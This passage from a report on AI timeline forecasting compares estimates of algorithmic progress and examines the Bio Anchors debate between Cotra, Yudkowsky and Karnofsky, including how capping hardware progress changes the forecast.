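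Their result depends on the choice of AlexNet as the target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates that the computation needed to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months. For 84% it halved every 5.4 months, and for 88% every 0.67 months, which would be a fall of more than 200,000-fold a year. Early models can reach an easy target with more training computation, so the measured saving from better algorithms is smaller. An early model might need an almost unlimited amount of computation to reach a hard target, so any newer model that reaches it appears to save an enormous amount. AGI is a harder target than any of these, and no old method has reached it, so there is no starting figure from which to measure a saving.

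### Fitting an equation to language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided choosing a single target by fitting one equation to 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. (Anson Ho also led the 2023 study of chip efficiency.) They began with a scaling law, an empirical formula for how a model's errors shrink as it grows:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

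L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word of a text. N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, D is the amount of training text, E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues let N and D count for more each year, as if later models were larger and trained on more text than they really were. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the yearly growth rates of these two adjustments.

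Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which people usually round to three. If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, the total saving would be about 22,000-fold, but the researchers cautioned that they never observed a saving that large, or even one of 10,000-fold.

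Budgets and methods improved together, so it is hard to tell which of them reduced the errors. The equation treats all laboratories as equally good in any year, although some have better algorithms and data than others. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower.

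Next-word prediction is also some distance from the abilities that AGI would need. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore used results from 38 benchmarks. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before scores approach the maximum, so the team combined them on one scale. From 1,324 results they estimated a capability for each of 179 models and a difficulty for each benchmark, such that a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. They then related capability C to training computation F:

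C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Estimating k requires models of different sizes trained in the same way. Only three families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep C constant, the natural logarithm of F must fall by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, a year, so the computation needed falls each year to about a sixth of its previous level.

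The estimate is very sensitive to k, because if extra computation adds little capability, better algorithms must explain most of the improvement. The first Llama family gives a fall of fivefold a year, the second fourfold, and Llama 3.1 20-fold. The team could not explain the difference. Including statistical error, the range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. When the team used the models with the best algorithms of their time instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

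### Catching up with an existing model

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly developers learn to match an existing model with less computation. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training computation than any before them. For models from 2023 to 2025, the computation required falls 16-fold a year by the median line and nearly 60-fold by a weighted average. After also considering other evidence, the author guessed 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

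Some of the individual lines are implausibly steep. The one for an index score of 45 falls 30,000-fold a year. It begins with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less estimated computation. Grok 3 had used a lot of computation for what it could do, so the drop doesn't mean that algorithms improved that much in a week. A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model were producing the whole result. The author removed both, and the average fell only to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold.

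Catching up is fast partly because a smaller "student" model can learn from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took 3% of the computation to train. These estimates count the computation used to train the student but not the teacher. Newer models also tend to use more computation while answering, which can make up for less training.

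The first AGI would have no earlier AGI to learn from, so using catch-up rates to reduce R would give a date that is too early for an upper bound. Those rates could help predict how soon a cheaper second AGI could follow.

The prices customers pay for AI give a partial check on estimates of algorithmic progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year in the price of a fixed level of capability. Those falls also reflect cheaper hardware, changes in pricing and distillation. After adjusting for hardware, the algorithmic part is close to the rate of algorithmic progress in training on text.

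### Savings that grow with the budget

The equations that Ho and his coauthors used in 2024 and 2025 assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation at any scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training models. They removed recent improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. Most had saved less than half of the computation. Going back to an LSTM, the standard network for language before 2017, raised the computation needed 7.9-fold. Multiplying the individual savings together gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for changes they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold saving for small models, compared with the 22,000-fold estimate.

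They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one.

Suppose the avoidable part of the loss shrinks in proportion to C^(−p) for the old design and C^(−q) for the new one, where C is training computation and q is larger than p. The new design then needs computation proportional to C^(p/q) to match an old model trained with C, so it reduces the computation needed by a factor proportional to C^(1 − p/q). This factor grows with C, even if no one improves the algorithms further.

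Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the computation used to train a typical notable model in 2023, about 10²² FLOP. They estimate that, at this scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352. A better division of computation between larger networks and more text, worked out in 2022, reduced it by another factor of 3.7. Both reductions depend on scale. The other changes they included together reduced it by a factor of 2.6. The total reduction is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it when measured in orders of magnitude.

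The result for 2023 extrapolates more than five orders of magnitude in compute beyond the LSTM experiments, which, as Epoch AI points out, used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. Earlier work on speech recognition supports the basic finding that some designs benefit more than others from extra computation, and this finding seems much more reliable than the figure of 352.

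The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts, a technique that activates only part of the network at a time. Compared with LSTMs, these models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year. They are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero.

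Because of this, a forecaster can easily count the same saving twice. If R is the computation that a very large transformer would need, it already includes the advantage of transformers at that scale. Reducing R at a rate measured against LSTMs would make the forecast date too early. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that treating better algorithms and more computation as interchangeable is valid only if algorithmic savings don't depend on scale, and lists measurements at several scales among the data that researchers still need.

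### Better data counted as better algorithms

If algorithmic efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe because the two models' designs are not very different. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argued that better data accounts for most of the gain that design doesn't explain. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, and now they select, rewrite and generate text to suit what they want a model to do. Most estimates count the resulting savings in compute as algorithmic progress because they can't separate the effects of data from those of algorithms. Millidge also saw signs that algorithms had begun to contribute more by 2025.

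Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) tested the idea by training small models on combinations of old and new methods and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each. The combinations drew on one published training method and one public text collection for each of several years from 2019 to 2025. On a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newest text reduced the computation needed 12-fold and the newest method reduced it 3.7-fold. Replacing both at once reduced it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, much less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two separate reductions.

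Patel and Han expected a lower figure than the usual threefold because their models were too small to benefit from changes that help at large scale. Many improvements in method also prevent very large training runs from breaking down, which makes more computation usable but does not reduce the computation a small run needs. However, careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which can learn from poor text as well as good.

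The table converts the estimates to a common unit.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall in computation | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 0.23 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Next-word prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 0.43 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks, most capable models | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 0.78 |
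| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known changes since LSTMs, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold | 0.32 |
| Patel and Han | Small models, methods and data, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold | 0.20 |

Epoch AI's own guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. It includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or problem solver, for which there is little public data. The guess may be a sensible one for the next year or two, but a low value is safer for an upper bound, as it is for g. The two lowest estimates for language models are 0.20 and 0.32, both still above the 0.15 for hardware. Bio Anchors assumed slower algorithmic progress than most of these estimates. None of these estimates covers discovering how to build AGI.

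### Whether progress would continue without better hardware

All of these measurements come from periods when computation was getting cheaper, and those for language models also come from a period of rapidly growing budgets. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the computation used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites growth of roughly 140% a year in AI laboratories' headcount since ChatGPT appeared. Algorithms might not keep improving at the measured rates if these conditions ended.

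Savings that depend on scale would certainly slow down. If a transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% when computation grows 4.1-fold, it grows about 2.2-fold for every tenfold increase in computation. Once budgets level off and computation grows only as fast as its price falls, at 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, the advantage grows by about 13% a year, and it stops growing if computation does.

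New algorithms might also become harder to find. A change that helps only large models can look worthless in a small experiment. Conversely, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas work at small scale but fail at large scale. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most of the clever algorithms would never have appeared if the price of computation had stayed the same, because researchers could not have afforded the necessary trial and error. This is plausible, but nobody has observed AI research under those conditions.

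The best evidence on the other side comes from older fields. In an experiment described by Ho and colleagues (2024), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran SAT programs from 2019 on computers from 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems. New algorithms therefore improved performance as much as twenty years of new hardware did, and people could have used them on the old machines. The experiment doesn't show whether people with only the old machines would have invented them, which is the commenter's point. Koch and colleagues (2022) found that better algorithms alone made programs for mixed integer problems 50 times faster between about 2001 and 2020, and that the programs kept improving rapidly after hardware gains had slowed.

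Better data may depend less on growing budgets. Patel and Han detected its benefits in training runs about 50 million times smaller than Grok 4's. Epoch AI also notes that AI capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. But most of the collections Patel and Han tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, and the gains from selecting more carefully are limited. Models can generate new training text, but Patel and Han did not test how well that works.

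Algorithms can reach a point where they can't be improved further, even while hardware keeps improving. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced families of algorithms across computer science and found that researchers improved 34% of the known families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades. The share may have fallen because some algorithms were already as good as theory allows, and because researchers had already found the easy improvements to others.

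If hardware stalled, laboratories would still have their existing computers. They could run as many experiments each year as before, and they would have a backlog of ideas to try. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) puts the lag between slower growth in computation and slower progress in AI at perhaps two or three years. The evidence as a whole suggests that algorithms would keep improving after a stall, but more slowly than now, though it is too weak to estimate how much more slowly.

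The answer matters a great deal for the evolution anchor, which is 14.3 orders of magnitude beyond Grok 4. If hardware supplies 3.3 of them and then stops improving, algorithms must supply the other 11. This would take 56 years at Patel and Han's rate, or 23 years at threefold a year, provided that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on hardware. But the 22,000-fold saving that Ho and colleagues extrapolated in 2024 is only 4.3 orders, and the 44-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown measured is 1.6. Researchers have recorded nothing close to 11 orders, and their measurements concern training neural networks rather than rerunning evolution.

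Algorithms add much less if they improve only when computation grows. If future designs improve on today's in the way that transformers improved on LSTMs, each order of magnitude of extra computation saves about another 0.35 orders. The 3.3 orders from cheaper hardware then become about 4.5 orders of effective compute, after which both kinds of progress stop. The evolution anchor would stay out of reach on a fixed budget, so it would give no upper bound. If AGI requires 10³⁰ FLOP, that is probably affordable with conventional chips anyway, so whether algorithmic progress depends on growth in computation affects only the arrival date.

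## How ignorance of the algorithm differs from ignorance of the hardware

The measured rates of algorithmic progress all concern results that someone had already achieved. Nobody has achieved AGI, so a forecaster has to ask whether any workable method exists before asking how fast the compute it needs will fall.

Uncertainty about future hardware, unlike uncertainty about the algorithm, is mostly about one quantity, the price of computation. Records of that price go back to 1850, and physics sets a minimum for it. A forecast can be badly wrong, but the error can be measured in orders of magnitude and usually shows up within a decade or two.

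Some of our ignorance about algorithms is of the same kind as our ignorance about hardware. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* recounts that Cotra was least certain about the rate of algorithmic progress, and that her error there was enough to make her whole estimate wrong. But she had chosen a number, so later measurements could show that it was too low. We can't check in this way whether any known method would produce AGI, because there is no unit for how close a method is to working, no series of earlier successes to extrapolate, and no known limit on how many ideas are still missing.

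### Two factors

For AGI to arrive by some date, people must know a method that works and be able to afford the computation it needs. Leaving aside wars, bans and loss of interest, the chance of AGI by then is

P = K × A

where K is the chance that people know a workable method by that date, and A is the chance that they can afford it if they do. With K at 0.6 and A at 0.5, the chance of AGI is 0.30. If hardware improves so much that A rises to 0.9, the total rises to 0.54. Free computation would raise A to 1 and the total to 0.60, and no further improvement in hardware could raise it above that.

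| Chance that a workable method is known (K) | A = 0.5 | A = 0.9 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

A discovery can raise both factors, because a new method may also need less computation. Cheaper hardware raises only A, unless it also helps researchers find methods.

K should rise with time as researchers keep working, but nobody knows how fast. If they have a constant 2% chance each year of finding a workable method, K is 55% after 40 years and 87% after a century. If the chance is 0.5% each year, K is only 18% after 40 years and 39% after a century. The past gives only weak evidence about which rate is right. Seventy years of AI research without AGI are about three times as likely at the lower rate, and that comparison ignores how much the field has grown. By contrast, price data would easily settle a fourfold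 disagreement about the present rate of hardware progress.

The choice of method also tends to move K and A in opposite directions. Rerunning evolution has a fairly high K because evolution has produced intelligence once, but its A is close to zero on conventional chips. Training a larger version of today's neural networks has a much higher A, but people disagree about its K. Combining the K from evolution with the A from neural networks would be a mistake, because no single method has both.

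### What a discovery can change

Suppose people know several methods that would work, with requirements R₁, R₂ and so on. A project would use the cheapest, so the requirement that matters is

R = min(R₁, R₂, …)

Discovering a new method adds a number to this list, which can't raise the minimum. In the invented example, where the known method needs 10³³ FLOP, finding one that needs 10³⁶ wouldn't change the wait, while finding one that needs less would shorten it. Yudkowsky calls knowledge "a ratchet that usually only turns one way".

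This holds only if the methods on the list work. If the 10³³ method is the only one and it doesn't work, the wait goes from 40 years to unknown, because there is no longer a minimum amount of computation that would guarantee AGI.

AI researchers were close to that position in the mid-2000s. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* gives the example of the Netflix Prize, a $1 million competition that began in 2006 for programs that could predict film ratings. The winning entry in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models rather than using one much larger model. According to Yudkowsky, wider neural networks didn't help much at the time and deeper ones didn't work. Researchers therefore had no standard way to get better results from far more computation, and a hundred times as much hardware would not by itself have given them one.

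Adam Shimi, a commenter on the same dialogue, argued that anyone who knows how to turn computation into AGI already knows how to build AGI, and must be very close to having it. A firm upper bound would then be available only when it was too late to be useful. This seems right for methods that cost little more than current budgets allow. But a known method can still be far too expensive to run, and the evolution anchor is an attempt to describe such a method.

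### Yudkowsky's argument from knowledge

Yudkowsky argues that the computation needed for AGI depends on what its designers know, which we can't learn from biology. He imagines giving researchers in 1960 a computer of unlimited power. They knew so little about minds that their most efficient route to AGI might have been a huge evolutionary tournament between programs, requiring around 10⁴³ operations. (He is quoting an older estimate from memory, so the difference from Cotra's 10⁴¹ hardly matters.) Researchers now have gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. He estimates that this lowers the computation needed by about ten orders of magnitude. More knowledge would lower it further, towards the amount needed to run a single brain and then below it. In the most extreme case, he imagines a textbook from the future with instructions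 for building AI on a home computer from 1995.

The amount of computation evolution had used and the speed of a brain were the same in 1960 as in 2020, so a forecaster can't use either figure to determine how much computation AGI takes at a given level of knowledge.

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if we were certain the law was true, we couldn't say when the world would end without knowing today's minimum. But an upper limit on that minimum would be enough to give a latest date. Suppose the cleverest person alive has an IQ of 190 and we somehow knew that today's minimum was no higher than 250. The danger would then be at most 90 years away. An upper bound on when AGI arrives likewise depends on whether biology can supply a limit like the 250.

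He also compares computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. AI systems use energy very differently from brains, and he expects them to use computation just as differently. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky answers that he would be interested in a forecast based on power if the facts about power resembled those about computation. For example, AI performance would have to improve systematically as AI used more power for useful work, and AI would need to have reached roughly insect-like abilities at roughly the power an insect uses.

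Karnofsky's answer is a reasonable defense of computation as a rough guide, but the energy comparison shows the problem with using the brain's speed to set an upper bound. The brain runs on 20 watts, so that is enough power for a system with the right design. Computers have had 20 watts for decades without becoming intelligent, because nobody had the design. The same argument applies to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. An estimate of the computation in evolution is harder to dismiss this way, because it includes the search that found the design. Such an estimate is meant to let computation replace knowledge of the design, and Yudkowsky assumes that it can in his own story about 1960.

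### Testing the argument on past AI

Bio Anchors accounts for growing knowledge of algorithms by assuming that the computation needed for a task halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky takes this to imply that people could have matched GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019, with only techniques from 2017 and about twice as much computation. They could also have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, with techniques from 2006 and 8 to 16 times as much. He finds both implausible. The experiments with older network designs described above partly support him, because the advantage of a newer design grew with scale, so no fixed multiplier can describe it.

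Cotra replied in the comments that her compute requirement doesn't describe a fixed algorithm. To define how hard a task is in a given year, she imagines a largish team of good researchers who start work on it that year, with about two to five years to finish and as much money as they want, possibly more than exists in the world. The task's difficulty is the cost of their best plan, and the compute requirement is the computation they would buy. The researchers in 2006 could therefore invent new techniques during the project. She thought a team could have matched GPT-2 a couple of years early with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo several years early with significantly more, but she wasn't sure of the ratios.

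This answers the test as Yudkowsky stated it, but her R now includes a guess about what good researchers would invent in a few years, so it combines the two factors that the simple model keeps apart. We know that a team eventually succeeded at Go, but we have to assume that the imaginary team would succeed at AGI.

A forecaster can also keep Cotra's framework and discard the biology. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo says in the comments on the dialogue that he does this, using his own probabilities for how much computation would be enough. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* fairly objects that estimating the requirement is the hard part. The rest of the calculation is still useful, but the date then depends on the forecaster's judgment of current methods, and biology only informs that judgment.

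### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky thinks most of Yudkowsky's criticism targets an assumption Bio Anchors doesn't make. Cotra estimated when one expensive route to transformative AI would become affordable, without claiming that anyone would take it. Karnofsky quotes her view that by then somebody will plausibly have succeeded "through that route or any cheaper route".

The logic is sound, since it is the same point about the minimum of a list. But Cotra says her argument holds only if the expensive route is possible at all, and Yudkowsky doubts that it is. In his dialogue, a character representing Open Philanthropy, the foundation that commissioned Bio Anchors, asks whether the calculation at least gives a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky answers that the proposed design probably couldn't produce human intelligence. He suspected a GPT-style network, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained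 with the techniques of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. He guessed it would behave like GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and not much better.

Karnofsky thinks something fairly close to the GPT design is a strong contender, though he doesn't claim that the exact design would work. He also thinks people would have decades to produce the missing innovations and training environments. He calls a slightly modified version of the disputed assumption "tentative and probably true."

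Developers have since built networks of the same general family that perform much better than GPT-4, which favors Karnofsky's view. But they have also changed how they train these networks, so they haven't run the exact experiment Yudkowsky described. The improvement over GPT-4 also doesn't prove that the approach will reach AGI.

Karnofsky's position counts on decades of further invention, so it also isn't quite a bound from a known method. He is betting that K will be high by the time the computation is affordable. In the comments on Karnofsky's reply, Kokotajlo says Cotra gave a 10% chance that no amount of computation, not even 10⁷⁰ FLOP, would be enough with the ideas of 2020. On that view, unlimited hardware would give at most a 90% chance of success without new ideas. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her best guess left a 20% chance of no transformative AI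 by 2100, and her conservative estimate left 40%. Kokotajlo points out that anyone who finds 10% too low can change it in her spreadsheet. Anyone who does so would have no measurement to base the new figure on.

### Data as part of the method

Another commenter on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* thought training data was the weakest part of the case. He argued that language models were lucky because they can learn from any text. The model is trained to predict the next word, which can be checked against the text itself. It is unclear whether text contains enough information to teach everything AGI would need, or how developers would find out. A method can't work without suitable data, so this is a reason to lower K.

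Kokotajlo replied that money can usually buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on computation for one training run could spend another $1 billion to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year each for five years to collect data and build training environments. Karnofsky called the objection one of the most compelling against Bio Anchors, but he expected people to overcome this obstacle, like others, within several decades unless it was prohibitively difficult. He also suggested that AI systems could learn by competing with one another, since much of the challenge in the human environment came from other people.

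These replies are persuasive for tasks where someone can tell a good answer from a bad one. Two thousand professionals can write and grade accounting problems, but they would have a much harder time grading original research whose value may take years to become clear. Karnofsky's argument makes it likely that people would work hard on the problem, which is a good reason to expect K to rise, though how high is still a matter of judgment.

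### Too high and not high enough

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character makes a good objection to Yudkowsky's position. The character argues that he can't claim both that the estimate is predictably too high and that it fails to provide an upper bound, because if it is too high, the computation it describes must be more than enough. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice to that", but he thinks the biological estimate provides very little information about when AGI will arrive. He separately expects AGI earlier than Cotra did, based on his own view of AI.

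The claims are consistent because they can concern different methods. A brain-sized GPT might fail no matter how much computation it gets, while some undiscovered design might need far less. AGI could then arrive before Cotra's date, but her calculation would not have guaranteed it. If researchers never found the other design, AGI would never arrive, even with more than enough hardware. An early best guess therefore does not support an upper bound unless the forecaster can also explain why the guess is unlikely to be far too early.

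### Computation as a research tool

So far, this report has treated K and A as separate, but abundant computation may help researchers discover algorithms, as Shulman argued in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. More computation lets researchers run more experiments. It has also let them refine how chess programs evaluate positions, and it makes algorithms that need a lot of computation more attractive to work on. Computation has grown by many orders of magnitude, while human effort in AI has grown by only a few. Shulman concluded that hardware accounts for more of the progress than growth in labor does, so forecasters are right to pay the most attention to it.

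The history of neural networks fits this account. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped make them work, has listed four earlier obstacles. Labeled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, researchers chose the networks' starting values badly, and they used the wrong mathematical function inside the artificial neurons. The last two are gaps in knowledge, but people with fast computers could plausibly close such gaps by trial and error.

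A commenter objected that slow growth in labor doesn't mean labor is unimportant. Researchers make new discoveries every year even if their number stays constant, so algorithms keep improving. Shulman acknowledged that if computation and labor had always grown together, the historical record could not show which mattered more, but he thought other evidence, such as experiments with old software on new hardware, could help.

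One such comparison, from the same comments, uses chess. Fritz won the world computer championship in 1995. The algorithms of Stockfish 8, a much later program, would have cut the computation needed to win by a factor of about 50, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000. On this measure, hardware contributed several times as much as software. But software contributed more if the goal is the playing strength of 2015, because the old algorithms basically could not reach it on any hardware.

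Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested as an explanation that each algorithm improves with extra computation over a certain range and gains very little beyond it. A newer algorithm may perform only slightly better than an old one within the old one's range. In his view, the main benefit of new algorithms is that their ranges extend further, so performance can keep improving as computation grows.

If Xu is right, K depends partly on hardware, because people have little reason to look for an algorithm that works at 10³⁰ FLOP until they can afford something near it. Suppose cheaper computation raises K from 0.6 to 0.75 and A to 0.9. The chance of AGI is then about 0.68, above the old ceiling of 0.60. This effect is probably real, and it means the simple model understates how much hardware helps. But it doesn't raise K to 1, nobody has measured how strongly K responds, and the effect would weaken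 if the price of computation stopped falling.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI systems can fully automate AI research, software could plausibly improve faster and faster even if hardware stayed the same. As with AI that speeds up chip design, an upper bound on when AGI arrives can't rely on this effect without assuming that AI already has most of the abilities of AGI.

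### Kosoy's condition

In a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, worked out what Xu's model would mean for biological estimates. Suppose that people always find the best algorithm for a given amount of computation soon after they can afford that amount. They will then match biology once they have as much computation as it used, or sooner if its algorithm is not the best. The biological figure is therefore an upper bound on R.

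It is enough for people to find the best algorithm in some wide class of algorithms that they can discover, even if a better one exists outside it. Kosoy adds in a footnote that evolution must then have been unable to discover algorithms outside that class. Otherwise the brain might use an algorithm that people never find, and matching the brain's computation would not be enough.

The footnote's claim is plausible, since engineers can study brains and run their own evolutionary searches. But they may not be able to run a search as large as evolution's, and they have studied the brain for a long time without working out how it learns.

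The assumption that people find the best algorithm soon is harder to defend, and testing it depends on which biological quantity we use. Supercomputers passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed by 2005, 21 years ago, and the largest training runs use far more computation than a brain does in a lifetime. If either quantity is the right one, people have had enough computation for years without finding the algorithm. So either discovery is slow or the relevant biological quantity is much larger.

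Kosoy's condition may well hold for the evolution anchor, the obvious larger figure, but conventional chips can't make 10⁴¹ FLOP affordable. Cotra gave most of her weight to figures in between, which estimate the computation needed to train a brain-sized network with modern algorithms. Kosoy could not see how Xu's model would justify those figures. Modern algorithms might stop benefiting from extra computation before networks reach that size, and the algorithms that replace them might need a very different amount. Forecasters who use the intermediate figures as an upper bound therefore need separate evidence that current methods will keep improving with more computation until AGI.

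## Forecasting models when the hardware trend is capped

Cotra's 2020 report, Bio Anchors, is the fullest formal version of the argument that cheaper computation will lead to AGI. It combines a range of compute requirements with forecasts of computing prices, budgets and algorithmic progress, and gives a probability for each year. Its figures are now out of date, but every assumption is a number in a public spreadsheet, so anyone can make prices stop falling earlier and see how much the probabilities fall.

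### The compute requirement in Bio Anchors

Cotra considered six hypotheses about R, the amount of computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, by the forecaster Matthew Barnett, describes how she built them.

Two of Cotra's six hypotheses are the lifetime anchor and the evolution anchor. Three more start with a neural network that does as much computation as a human brain, adjusted because artificial networks may be less efficient. The network's size determines its number of parameters, and experience with existing networks shows roughly how many training examples that many parameters require. These three hypotheses differ in how much computation each example takes, which Cotra calls the effective horizon. A language model's guess can be checked after every word, so its horizon is short. If a system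 must work on a task for a long time before anyone can judge the result, each example takes far more computation. The sixth hypothesis, the genome anchor, bases the number of parameters on the human genome and assumes a long horizon.

Cotra expected better algorithms to reduce each requirement, but only up to a limit. The table gives her median requirement for 2020, the time it takes to halve, and her median for 2100.

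| Anchor | Median in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time (years) | Median in 2100 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 | 10²⁶ |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 | 10³⁴ |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 | 10³⁶ |

The lifetime figure is 10,000 times the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs during childhood, so it allows for training methods much less efficient than a child's learning. The compute requirement for a brain-sized network differs by seven orders of magnitude between the short and long horizons.

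Each anchor is a spread of possible values around its median. Cotra combined the anchors in a weighted sum, with most of the weight on the neural network ones. The combined distribution gives some probability to every amount from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

### From a requirement to a date

The chance that the necessary computation is affordable by year t is

Pₜ = Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(Bₜ × Hₜ × Aᵢₜ)

Here wᵢ is the weight on anchor i, and Fᵢ(x) is the chance, if that anchor is right, that x FLOP would be enough with 2020 methods. B is the largest budget anyone would spend on one training run, H is the computation a dollar buys, and Aᵢ is the factor by which better algorithms since 2020 reduce the computation needed. Because B, H and Aᵢ are multiplied, a tenfold gain in one can offset a tenfold loss in another.

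Cotra assumed a training-run budget of $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes her reasoning. The largest technology companies had $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash and could perhaps borrow up to half of their market value, which was close to $1 trillion each. She capped the budget at 1% of the output of the world's largest economy, which she assumed would grow by 3% a year. For comparison, the Manhattan Project had cost about 1.7% of a year's US output over five years, and the Apollo program about 3.6% over its four peak years.

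Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years for about 50 years and then level off. Those 20 halvings would make computation about a million times cheaper. Her assumed rate was slower than the old trend but faster than the one she found for 2008 to 2018, when the price halved every three to four years. She did not want to extrapolate that recent slowdown for several times as long as it had lasted.

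The chip changes she could foresee accounted for only a small part of that improvement, about 144-fold in total. She expected engineers to exceed that eventually with new technologies such as optical computing. She considered the hardware forecasts the numbers in her report "most likely to be knowably mistaken". She had not interviewed any hardware experts about them and thought they became much less reliable after about 2040.

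Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that, with these inputs, the model gives a 10% chance that the computation will be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra used these figures as her forecast for transformative AI because she thought the factors that would delay it beyond that point and those that would bring it forward roughly cancelled out. Her most conservative plausible assumptions moved the median to about 2090, and her most aggressive ones to about 2040. In 2022 she adopted 2040 as her own median.

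### Stopping the fall in prices early

The blogger nostalgebraist changed the hardware cap in Cotra's spreadsheet and left the other inputs alone. If computers stopped improving after 2020, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 fell from 78% to 34%. If they improved 864-fold, six times the foreseeable 144-fold improvement, the chance was 52%. He concluded that the forecast depends on Moore's law.

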